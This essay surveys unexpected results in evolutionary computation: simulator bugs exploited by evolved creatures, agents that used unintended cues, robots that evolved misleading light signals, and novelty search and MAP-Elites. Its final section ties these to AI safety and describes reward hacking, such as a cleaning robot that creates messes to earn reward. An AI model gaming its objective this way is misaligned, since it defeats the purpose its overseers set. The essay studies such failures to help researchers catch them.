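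Some of Krcah's swimmers also had small body parts, such as a fin on the back, that seemed carefully placed but did nothing obvious. Krcah traced one fin to a large random block that an early ancestor had acquired. Mutations in his system could not delete blocks, so when this one began to hinder swimming, selection favoured mutations that shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm.

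### Soft robots that vibrated across the floor

Nearly twenty years after Sims, evolved bodies were not obviously more complex or natural than his. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues suspected that rigid building blocks were one reason. They instead evolved robots made of soft cells, with two kinds of muscle that contracted in opposition and two kinds of passive material, one stiff and one soft.

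To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It used shorter steps for robots with many cells, on the assumption that they were less stable, and longer steps for robots with few. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution then reduced the robots to only a few cells.

Long time steps let such a robot gain energy from the floor. The simulator checked for contact only at the end of each step, when the robot's lowest cells could already be below the surface. It then pushed those cells upward. A real object slows down as it presses into a surface, and gets back at most the energy it has lost. These cells entered the floor without slowing down, so the push gave them energy they had not lost. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

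The energy gained can rise steeply with the length of the time step. A cell falling at one metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre into the floor during a 1-millisecond step, and up to 10 millimetres during a 10-millisecond step. If the floor pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns rises with the square of the depth, so the longer step can yield 100 times as much.

The researchers increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. The system also produced gaits that did not depend on faults in the simulator. One robot crawled like an inchworm by contracting opposing regions of muscle in turn. Another had long, thin limbs stiffened by the hard material and moved rather like a galloping horse. The likeness to animals was partly due to the researchers' choice of materials, which resembled muscle and bone. But the researchers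 had not specified where the materials should go, and selection rewarded only arrangements that moved well.

### An aircraft brake with no force

Simulator faults matter just as much in tasks that do not involve walking. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much strain on it, the cable or the pilot.

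Feldt expected to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious, and when he found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, he examined the simulator.

The programs were producing forces too large for the computer's memory format. The largest number that 16 bits can store, for example, is 65,535, and adding 1 to it gives a stored result of 0. Feldt's simulator sometimes recorded a force that would have torn a real aircraft apart as zero. Because zero force means no strain, the program received a perfect score.

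In a correct simulator, more force means more strain and a worse score, so gradual selection for gentler braking would lead away from this solution. The programs probably reached it by starting with extreme forces, since random programs easily produce extreme numbers and some may have exceeded the limit before selection had much effect. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find errors in software.

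### Q*bert and the blinking platforms

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops between platforms and has to avoid enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play it from screen images. They used an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s that repeatedly varies one set of numbers. In this case, the numbers were a network's 1.7 million weights, which were initially random.

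In each round, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added different random noise to the weights of each, and let each copy play one game. It then averaged the 50 best copies, counting higher-scoring copies more heavily, and used the result as the network to copy in the next round. Each run lasted ten hours on 400 processors.

One resulting agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life, but the points for the dead enemy earned it a new one, so it could repeat the trick. Lehman and colleagues instead write that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life.

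The experimenters also contributed to this behaviour by letting each trial continue after a death, which they did to allow strategies that span several lives. If the first death had ended the trial, the agent could not have repeatedly earned points by jumping off the edge.

A second agent exploited a bug that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about. It completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it restarted from zero many times.

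This record came from a network that had evolved a sequence of moves that usually failed to trigger the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games with slightly different starting conditions, and 22 ended with low scores. The average was 263,242, so the other eight games must have brought close to a million points each. The networks from the other two training runs averaged only about 16,700 and 5,100.

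### Why the shortcut often comes first

In most of these cases, the unwanted solution was much easier to reach than the intended one. Walking requires a suitable body and a controller that moves its parts in the right order, while falling requires only height. If one random creature in 100 is tall enough to score well by falling, and one in a million can walk, an initial population of 300 will contain three good fallers on average and have a 0.03 per cent chance of containing a walker.

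The shortcut also has to improve in small steps or be common enough to appear by chance. A slightly taller creature falls slightly further, so selection can start from almost any body and increase its height. Removing a cell from one of Cheney's robots could lengthen the time step and make the next removal worthwhile. Feldt's overflow could not be reached gradually, but extreme numbers were apparently common enough for evolution to find it by chance.

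Once the shortcut has spread, it also keeps better solutions from getting started. Sims kept the 60 best of 300 creatures. A clumsy walker that scored 0.01 m/s would have been eliminated in competition with four-metre poles that scored 0.20 by falling, even if its descendants could eventually have outrun them. After he removed the reward for falling, such a walker competed only with other clumsy walkers.

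Unanticipated behaviour does not require a fault in the simulator. The submarine game Seaquest worked as intended, but most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues ended with an agent that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This poor strategy was easy to reach and scored far more than random play, and the researchers think their algorithm then had difficulty moving beyond it. In other experiments, a sorting program could easily pass its tests by returning an empty list, and robots required to walk without their feet touching the ground could validly do so on their elbows.

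Evolution can often reach a simulator's errors easily because they give a body what it would otherwise need coordinated movement to get. Sims thought that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any error that leaks energy. This is too strong as a general rule, because an error helps only if random variation can reach it. Two of the three Q*bert runs, for example, never found the blinking platforms. But it is a sensible assumption for someone building a simulator, who cannot know in advance which errors evolution can reach.

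## Preferences that tracked something other than the food, 2007–2022

Even a simulator without errors can contain regularities that its author did not intend, such as a fixed order of events. Selection depends only on what agents do in the conditions they meet, so an agent that responds to such a regularity may do just as well as one that recognises food, provided both act the same way in those conditions. To find out which cue the agents use, an experimenter has to change the conditions so that the two cues lead to different actions.

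### Food, poison, food, poison

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved neural networks that had to learn which items were safe to eat. An agent met one item at a time and either ate it or left it. If it ate the item, its network received a reward signal for food or a punishment signal for poison. The researchers reassigned edibility at random for each lifetime, so a genome could not encode in advance which items were safe.

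Lehman and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the experiment, some networks scored highly with hardly any connections or inner neurons, while ignoring most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore succeed by, for example, leaving the next item after a reward and eating it otherwise. The table applies this rule to eight items in each kind of order.

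| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating order | food | poison | food | poison | food | poison | food | poison | |
| Action | eat | leave | eat | leave | eat | leave | eat | leave | 8 of 8 |
| Random order | food | food | poison | poison | food | poison | poison | food | |
| Action | eat | leave | eat | eat | eat | leave | eat | eat | 4 of 8 |

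When food and poison alternate, the rule is always right, except for one mistake if the first item is poison. If each item is equally likely to be food or poison regardless of what came before, the rule is right half the time on average, which is no better than eating everything or nothing.

Randomising the order solved the problem. In the published experiment, each summer has two foods and two poisons, and the agent meets each item once a day. After five days, winter brings four different items, and the first four return the next summer. A lifetime lasts three such years. The random order still has a slight regularity, because with equal numbers of both each day, the item after a food is more likely to be poison. Averaged over the six possible orders of a day, the rule in the table is right 13 times in 24, or about 54 per cent.

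A real learner can do much better. An agent that ate every unfamiliar item once and made no other mistakes would eat two poisonous items in its first summer and two in its first winter, getting 116 of 120 decisions right, or 97 per cent. If it forgot everything between seasons, it would make 12 mistakes and score 90 per cent.

After 20,000 generations, the best networks had a median score of 94 per cent when selection favoured both performance and fewer connections, and 78 per cent when it favoured performance alone. Ellefsen and colleagues tested the networks in 80 new lifetimes, so alternation cannot explain these scores. The shortcut needs very few connections, so it might have done particularly well when selection favoured fewer.

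On this experiment's measure of memory, networks that had never learned which items were food appeared to have perfect memories, because they had nothing to forget. The researchers therefore compared only the 50 best of the 100 runs under each condition.

### Blue light at the food and at the poison

Agents can also use one another's behaviour as a cue. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved simulated robots that searched for food in colonies of ten, in an arena three metres square. Real robots with the evolved controllers later behaved the same way. A food source and a poison source both emitted red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the shade of the paper underneath. It gained a point for every 50-millisecond step at the food and lost one for every step at the poison.

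Each robot could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Switching it on carried no penalty in itself, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and robots that followed the light could push the signaller away.

The controller had 30 weights, initially random, which connected ten inputs directly to the robot's two tracks and its lamp. Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers varied whether the members of a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the next generation descended from the 200 best robots or from all the robots in the 20 best colonies. They evolved 20 populations under each of the four combinations, and repeated the experiments with the lights disabled.

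| Colony members | Parents of the next generation | Where robots signalled | Colony scores compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | At the food in 12 populations, at the poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | At the food or at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | At the food or at the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from the food | Lower |

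The robots evolved to approach or avoid blue light, although neither the arena nor the fitness function gave it any value. Among clones selected by colony, robots approached blue in all 12 populations that signalled at the food and avoided it in seven of the eight that signalled at the poison. The same food, poison and scoring therefore produced opposite preferences, each useful only because of what the other robots did.

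Signalling at the food worked better, with a mean score of 260 compared with 197 for signalling at the poison. But none of these populations switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. Floreano and colleagues explain that changing only the signal or only the response destroys the communication. For example, if robots avoid blue light, a robot that lights up at the food drives its clones away from the food.

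Switching was easier where the existing signal was weak. Clones selected by colony signalled 82 per cent of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18 per cent for clones selected individually and 24 per cent for unrelated robots selected by colony. Four populations under the last two regimes switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

When unrelated robots competed individually, they tended to emit blue light far from the food. In 17 of 20 populations, other robots still approached the light, although one would expect them to learn to avoid or at least ignore it. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction dated from the early generations, when robots lit up at random. More robots gathered at the food than elsewhere, so blue light helped robots find it. Once robots followed blue light, those that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away. The attraction weakened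 over the last 200 generations, which fits this account.

### How robots came to hide the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) traced this process generation by generation in unrelated robots that competed individually. In one experiment, they forced every robot to switch its light on at random half the time. After the second generation, there was always more blue light near the food than elsewhere because robots stayed there. After generation 9, the robots were consistently attracted to blue light.

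In another experiment, the use of the light could evolve. To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's field of view into quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time that the food lay in the quarter of each rank, the information is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

The value of I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the ranking is always enough to locate it. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. I would also be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time.

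After the peak, robots used their lights less, especially near the food. From generation 53 onwards, they were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. But the information never fell to zero. In the last ten generations, 11 per cent of robots still lit up more than half the time they were at the food, while 62 per cent never lit up there.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts fewer competitors and loses less. Mutation can then keep restoring the tendency to light up there. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth for the last 250 generations, robots at the food lit up 8 per cent of the time instead of 12. But the light remained equally informative, because more robots now gathered at the food.

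The robots also differed widely in their response to blue. On average they were slightly attracted to it, but about a third avoided it and another third were more than twice as attracted as the average.

Lehman and colleagues add that some robots in competitive experiments still lit up at the food but drove behind it, where other robots could not see their light. Their source is a personal communication without figures, so this is weaker evidence than the published measurements.

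### Rich prey and poor prey

*A neural net architecture based on principles of neural plasticity and development* (Wood, Sabaj and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that chased two species of moving prey, one of which contained more calories. Their fitness was the number of calories they caught in a simulated lifetime of five minutes. The researchers chose the richer species at random in each generation, so these agents, like Ellefsen's, could not inherit the right choice and had to learn it. The genome contained 22 parameters that controlled how the network grew, wired itself and learned, rather than a list of connection weights.

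Agents caught two or three prey on average in the first generation and about 25 after 50 or 100 generations, mostly by moving in large, regular loops. A second, larger improvement usually came after several thousand generations, when agents headed for the nearest cluster of prey and turned back if their momentum carried them past it. They caught an average of 282 prey, with a standard deviation of 151, and strongly preferred the richer species. Part of the spread came from agents that still caught almost nothing.

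A preference shows in the share of each species an agent catches, not in its total intake. The richer species made up a third of the prey, so an agent that caught both species indiscriminately would take about 94 rich prey out of 282, and only a higher share would indicate a preference for it.

Because the calories were reassigned, an agent that inherited a preference for one species would choose correctly no more than half the time. But as Wood and colleagues describe the task, the richer species was always the rarer one. An agent that pursued whichever species was rarer would have made the same choices without learning anything about calories. Such a network may be unlikely to use this strategy, but only a test in a world where the richer prey was common could rule it out.

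Different runs reached this behaviour in different ways. Wood and colleagues report that the distributions of the 22 parameters in any two runs overlapped by less than 1 per cent. If the figure refers to all 22 parameters jointly, two runs may still have been similar on each one, since an 80 per cent overlap on every parameter could give an overall overlap of only 0.8²², or 0.7 per cent. Even so, the differences between runs mean that the fitness function did not determine how the agents' networks developed.

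### Finding out which cue an agent uses

The most direct way to test whether an agent is responding to the food is to separate the food from a cue that normally accompanies it. If the cue is the order in which items appear, changing the order does this. An agent that recognises the items still chooses correctly, while the accuracy of one that alternates its choices drops to about half.

Swapping the appearance of food and poison during an agent's lifetime can distinguish three explanations for its preference. If the agent follows the food immediately, it is using something other than appearance, such as smell. If it makes mistakes at first and then corrects them, it has learned what food looks like and can learn again. If it keeps choosing the old appearance, it prefers that appearance, either because it inherited the preference or because it can no longer change what it learned. Ellefsen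 and Wood reassigned values only between lifetimes or generations, which shows that an agent can learn but not whether it can relearn within its lifetime.

Researchers can remove a sensor from an evolved agent to test whether the agent's present behaviour depends on it. To find out how the sensor affects evolution, they can instead evolve a population without it from the start.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller used the second method in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. They evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each level. More closely related robots performed better, and their light indicated the food more reliably. In populations that were blind to blue light throughout, performance did not rise with relatedness, so communication accounted for the better performance of related robots. Among unrelated robots, blind populations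 did better than those that could see the light.

Wischmann, Floreano and Keller's *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* describes groups of 20 cloned robots that could emit blue or green light and could detect food only when they were on top of it. After 1,000 generations under identical conditions, each of the 20 populations used one colour to signal food. In nine of them, robots also emitted the other colour away from the food. Blocking this second signal reduced performance in those nine populations but made no significant difference in the other 11. The second colour therefore had a function where it had evolved, apparently to indicate that there was no food.

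Signalling frequency alone would not have established this. In the relatedness experiment, populations that signalled more performed better if their members were clones and worse if their members were unrelated.

Wischmann and colleagues also tested groups from different populations in the same arena, which they had never done during evolution. On their own, populations with one signal had scored an average of 0.196, compared with 0.168 for those with two. In mixed groups, populations with one signal scored 0.111 and those with two scored 0.140. Selection had never favoured resistance to foreign competitors, so this reversal could not have been predicted from the scores in the evolutionary runs.

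Each of these tests rules out only the cue it changes. Ellefsen's random order, for example, removed the strict alternation but left a weaker pattern within each day. A poor result after removing a sensor can also be misleading, because a network may need the sensor's typical input to steer properly even if it does not use that input to identify food. Replacing the sensor's readings with readings from another trial would keep them within their normal range while removing information about the current trial.

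### Preference, deception and lies

Floreano and colleagues call the lights far from the food "deceptive". National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* lists "flat-out lies" among the ways animals manipulate information, and compares them with the robots' behaviour. People have similarly described the Avida organisms that stopped replicating in the test as playing dead. Whether such words are appropriate depends partly on whether they describe what a behaviour does or what an agent understands.

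Biologists often define signals by their effects. Mitri, Floreano and Keller use the word for a behaviour that affects other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has also evolved. Deception in this sense requires a signal that benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, but the sender need not know anything. The experiments with disabled lights showed that the ability to signal harmed colonies of unrelated robots when selection acted on individuals.

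Functional definitions also connect the robots to biological theory. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, discusses robots that pushed food tokens to a nest. Unrelated robots pushed small tokens they could move alone, while related ones helped one another with large tokens at a cost to themselves. Biologists call such costly help altruism and expect it to evolve when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the receiver exceeds the cost to the helper, a condition called Hamilton's rule. The experiments confirmed the rule quantitatively. Winfield considers the model valuable though it is abstract and represents no particular animal.

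Critics of words like "lie" can point to how little the behaviour requires. Suppose the red light of the two sources adds 0.3 to a robot's lamp output everywhere, the food sensor subtracts 1 when the robot is at the food, and the lamp is on whenever the total is above zero. The lamp is then on everywhere except at the food. In Floreano's controllers, the food signal faded by 5 per cent per step after a robot left, so this lamp would come back on after 1.2 seconds. The robot would do the same if it were alone in the arena. A liar normally knows the truth and wants somebody else to believe otherwise, and nothing in this rule corresponds to that knowledge or desire.

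Another objection accepts the biologists' definition, under which lights away from the food count as deceptive signals only if they evolved because they misled others. They could instead be left over from the random lighting of the first generations, after selection had mainly removed the lights at the food. This explanation fits the 2009 experiment fairly well, because lighting decreased everywhere, and most near the food. "Information suppression", the term in that paper's title, is therefore better supported than "deception", and neither experiment supports "lies".

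"Preference" is less contentious if it refers only to behaviour. Researchers can use it to compare agents with very different networks, such as those from Wood's separate runs, and to predict what an agent will choose, which they can test by offering it a choice. The term also doesn't imply that an agent represents its goal, which would be hard to establish even for agents with inherited evaluation networks like those in Ackley and Littman's world.

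An observer can misidentify what an evolved agent prefers. Ellefsen's alternating networks had no preference for any item, although their scores alone suggested that they preferred food. They would have treated the same item differently depending on what came before it. Floreano's robots did prefer or avoid blue light, and testing their response to a lamp with no food nearby would reveal this. Calling it a preference for food would hide that a robot from one population would follow a blue light to the poison if it joined a population that signalled there.

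## Search for novelty and the first collection of surprises, 2008–2020

Experimenters selected the food-seeking robots and the falling block creatures by how well they met a stated goal. An accident with evolved pictures led the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley to try leaving the goal out of selection.

Stanley co-created Picbreeder, a website where people breed images. Users pick the images they like as parents, and the program mutates and recombines them to produce offspring. A mathematical function encodes each image, so a small change to the function can alter several parts of the picture at once. Lehman and colleagues report that Stanley was breeding from an image that resembled an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car, and that he soon bred a recognisable car.

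The picture of a car descended from pictures of alien faces, which nobody trying to breed a car would have chosen as a starting point. A fitness function that measured resemblance to a car would probably have given the faces low scores and eliminated them. One example is not enough to establish how often such indirect routes help, but it gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, an algorithm he developed with Joel Lehman.

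### Scoring a behaviour by its distance from others

Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of the place where a robot ends up. The novelty of a behaviour x is then its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

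The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which permanently stores behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The algorithm copies the candidates with the highest ρ and otherwise works as before.

In this invented example, k is 3 and two robots have finished their attempts at a maze. The fitness score is 300 minus the distance to the goal.

| | Distance to goal | Fitness | Distances to nearest neighbours | Novelty |
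|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 40 | 260 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Robot B | 120 | 180 | 20, 25, 30 | 25 |

Novelty search favours an agent that ends up far from where others have ended up, even when selection by fitness would favour a different agent. If many of its descendants end up in the same place, the distances there shrink and the advantage disappears. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored.

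### The deceptive maze

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot ran for 400 time steps and had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. The NEAT algorithm evolved the robots' neural controllers, starting with small networks and gradually adding neurons and connections.

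Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck there could score higher than one partway along the correct route. In the harder maze, the correct route led through areas with much lower scores. Lehman and Stanley compared selection for closeness to the goal, selection for novelty with k = 15, and random selection. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

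| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| For closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| For novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, it needed an average of about 56,000 robots to find a solution, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. NEAT had the same settings throughout, so the failures in the hard maze came from the fitness function, not from a lack of suitable mutations. *BR-NS* (2021) also reports that agents selected for distance got stuck in a deceptive maze that novelty search solved easily. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated novelty search on the original mazes, where it succeeded 49 times on the medium one and 48 times on the hard one, and tested it on two harder mazes, where it succeeded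 only 39 and 24 times.

Novelty search still made some use of the goal. The robots could sense the goal's direction, and the experimenters checked whether each robot had reached it. They also described each robot's behaviour by its final position, which determines whether it has solved the maze.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, varied this description of behaviour in the hard maze. Recording 200 points along each robot's path (400 numbers) did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares made it about three times slower. But when they described behaviour only by the distance to the goal, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots equally far from the goal then counted as alike wherever they were, so a robot in a dead end could keep one on the correct route from counting as novel.

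Novelty search did even worse when two of the maze's outer walls were removed, succeeding in only 5 of 100 runs, while fitness-based search succeeded in 2. Outside the maze, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering in slightly different directions, without learning to navigate. A novelty score can therefore be misspecified much like a fitness function, and the enclosed maze had helped by limiting the ways a robot could behave differently.

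In a second experiment with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly further than those evolved for distance. Rewarding distance can favour robots that fall as far as possible, as it did with Sims's block creatures. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but only until they become familiar. Staying upright may then be the next new behaviour.

### A grid of different champions

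Novelty search has no reason to improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggested using a fitness function to refine its results. MAP-Elites instead combines performance and variety throughout the search, by keeping the best candidate of each type. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight.
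2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell in a grid.
3. Generate random candidates, measure them and place each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its candidate, with or without crossover.
5. Measure the copy and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty or the copy performs better than the occupant, and discard it otherwise.
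6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until time runs out or the grid is full enough.

A made-up run with four robots shows how a slow candidate can be useful:

| Robot | Parent | Type | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random) | Tall, light | 0.20 m/s | Enters an empty cell |
| 2 | Robot 1 | Short, light | 0.05 m/s | Enters an empty cell |
| 3 | Robot 1 | Tall, light | 0.15 m/s | Discarded, because robot 1 is faster |
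| 4 | Robot 2 | Tall, light | 0.40 m/s | Replaces robot 1 |

The fastest robot descends from the slowest. An algorithm that kept only the fastest robot overall would have discarded robot 2, much as a search for cars would have discarded the alien face. Mouret and Clune argue that such indirect routes often lead to better solutions than a direct search, though they describe their experimental data as preliminary. Some cells may remain empty, either because no candidate could fill them or because the search does not find one. Researchers are still extending the method. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025), for example, extends it to several performance measures at once.

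### Walking with its feet in the air

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used such a grid to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The features were the shares of time that each leg touched the ground, recorded as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The search, run in simulation, filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait found for that combination.

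One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this cell was impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot started on its feet, but the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second. It also counted only contact by the feet, and the researchers had not considered that the robot could walk on another part of its legs.

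The variety of gaits also helped the physical robot adapt to damage. It tried a gait that the grid predicted would be fast, measured its speed and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached more than 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. With one leg missing, it walked at a median of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. Across four kinds of damage, it needed a median of eight trials and about a minute to adapt.

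MAP-Elites produced a similar surprise with a robot arm that moved a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In one experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But in some of the movements MAP-Elites found, the arm swept its gripper across the table and hit the box in a way that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then lift the box and carry it to many positions.

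Ordinary evolution can also compensate for a disabled part. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm when runs began to take five times as long. A bug had disabled the main motor, which turned the arm towards its target. The evolved controllers moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so inertia turned the whole robot a little each time.

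### Ninety submissions and no denominator

These stories come from the collection that Lehman and colleagues first released in 2018 and published in 2020. Researchers had long told each other such stories, but published papers tend to describe only the final, successful experiment. The organisers sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. They made the contributors co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

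Such a collection can prove that something is possible, and often explain how it happened. It also shows that researchers working independently got similar results. For example, Sims and Krcah both evolved creatures that scored well by falling, so the result was not due to one person's carelessness.

The collection cannot be used to estimate how often evolution surprises people, because nobody counted the projects. If the researchers who received the call had run 180 projects between them, 90 surprises would mean one in every two projects, but if they had run 9,000, it would mean one in a hundred. People are also more likely to remember and submit a good story than an uneventful run. The organisers then selected what they call the "greatest hits", which makes the sample even less typical.

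Lehman and colleagues call surprise common and suggest that it may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems". Their collection cannot support this because it includes only surprising cases. They propose surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. A survey would account for unsurprising runs too, but it would depend on memory. Researchers could measure the rate of surprise and guard against hindsight by writing down their predictions before each run.

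First-hand accounts can also contain errors. The disagreement over the lost life in Q*bert is a reason to check details against the original papers where they exist.

### Does surprise show creativity?

Many of these surprises arose simply because the experimenter overlooked part of the search space. The genome, the simulator and the fitness function determined in advance which outcomes were possible and how they would score. On this view, the surprises reflect the experimenter's incomplete knowledge rather than the algorithm's creativity.

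An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici supports this explanation. They built robots with two wheels and two light sensors and evolved the connection weights to see whether Braitenberg's crossed wiring would appear. Some robots instead backed into the light, and others approached it while spinning. Watson and Ficici later found that an extremely large share of the possible weights produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance that Braitenberg's solution required. Spinning was therefore more likely, and they might have expected it if they had first tested enough random weights.

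Although spinning was called an oversight, it worked at high motor speeds where Braitenberg's design failed, coped better with differences between the robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

Lehman and colleagues answer the general objection by warning about hindsight bias. The elbow walk seems obvious once readers know about it, but it did not seem obvious to a team that knew the robot well. This is a good defence of the experimenters, although it shows only that their surprise was reasonable.

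They argue that evolution is creative under a standard definition, which requires only that something be original and effective, so their argument does not depend on surprise. They concede that evolution lacks foresight and intention, but consider it parochial to deny that a process is creative when we would call its products creative if a person had made them. This argument holds even if a solution was already in the search space, because every machine that people have invented was also physically possible beforehand. The disagreement is about whether creativity requires a mind that understands what it is making, and more examples of evolved designs cannot settle that.

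This definition also excludes some of the surprises in the collection. One evolved lens system was twice as good as designs that earlier researchers had thought likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The system was original and scored highly, but it had no practical use.

Whether a result is surprising can also depend on who sees it. Carole Knibbe had noticed that genome size in her simulated organisms varied with the mutation rate, and she considered this trivial. Laurent Duret, a bioinformatician she met in a corridor, was astonished that the size of the non-coding parts of the genome also varied with the mutation rate, which no model had predicted.

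The evidence is better when somebody stated an expectation beforehand. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He then evolved several tables from random starting designs, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. One was built and remained in use for nearly two decades. This refuted the designers' prediction, but Bentley had contributed a great deal through fitness functions that rewarded a flat top, stability under load and low weight.

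### Lessons for stating goals in AI

The collection mainly advises researchers to distrust their own fitness functions. It recommends looking for ways an agent could exploit each design decision, and regularly watching what high-scoring candidates do. Scores alone had not revealed that Krcah's best jumpers were falling over. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) cites the collection when warning that the choice of objective can bias a search.

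Correcting a fitness function once is often not enough. William Punch and a group of physicists evolved arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which gave a very low energy under the model. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

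Lehman and colleagues connect these cases with AI safety, where researchers worry that a system may maximise a sensible-looking reward in a harmful way. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Lehman takes five problems identified by Dario Amodei and colleagues and applies them to evolved agents. The first two examples in the table come from Amodei and colleagues, and the others are invented for the same office-cleaning robot.

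| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot reaches its destination but knocks over a vase |
| Reward hacking | The robot earns a reward for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes |
| Scalable oversight | A person judges cleanliness better than a dirt sensor but cannot inspect the office after every trial |
| Safe exploration | The robot has to learn which objects are fragile without breaking them |
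| Distributional shift | The robot has learned on dry floors and meets a wet one |

Many of the evolution stories are cases of reward hacking. Few involve side effects, and Lehman points out that simulated worlds usually contain little besides the task. A robot cannot break a vase if the simulation doesn't include one, so an absence of side effects in simulation is no evidence that the robot would be safe in an office.

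One remedy for side effects that Lehman discusses is to let people choose the parents, as they do on Picbreeder. Someone watching would reject a falling pole immediately, but might easily miss that an agent tells circles from diamonds by width. People also tire of the work, so Lehman suggests sharing it among many people or training a model to imitate their choices.

Researchers could also penalise changes to the environment. A cleaning robot has to change its environment, however, so the penalty would need to distinguish dirt from a vase, which requires some of the knowledge missing from the fitness function.

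A third proposal is to accept a candidate that is good enough instead of looking for the highest score. This may prevent harm from extreme optimisation, but it does not help when evolution finds a shortcut before it finds the intended solution. If Sims had accepted the first creature to average 0.2 metres per second, it could well have been a four-metre pole that fell over.

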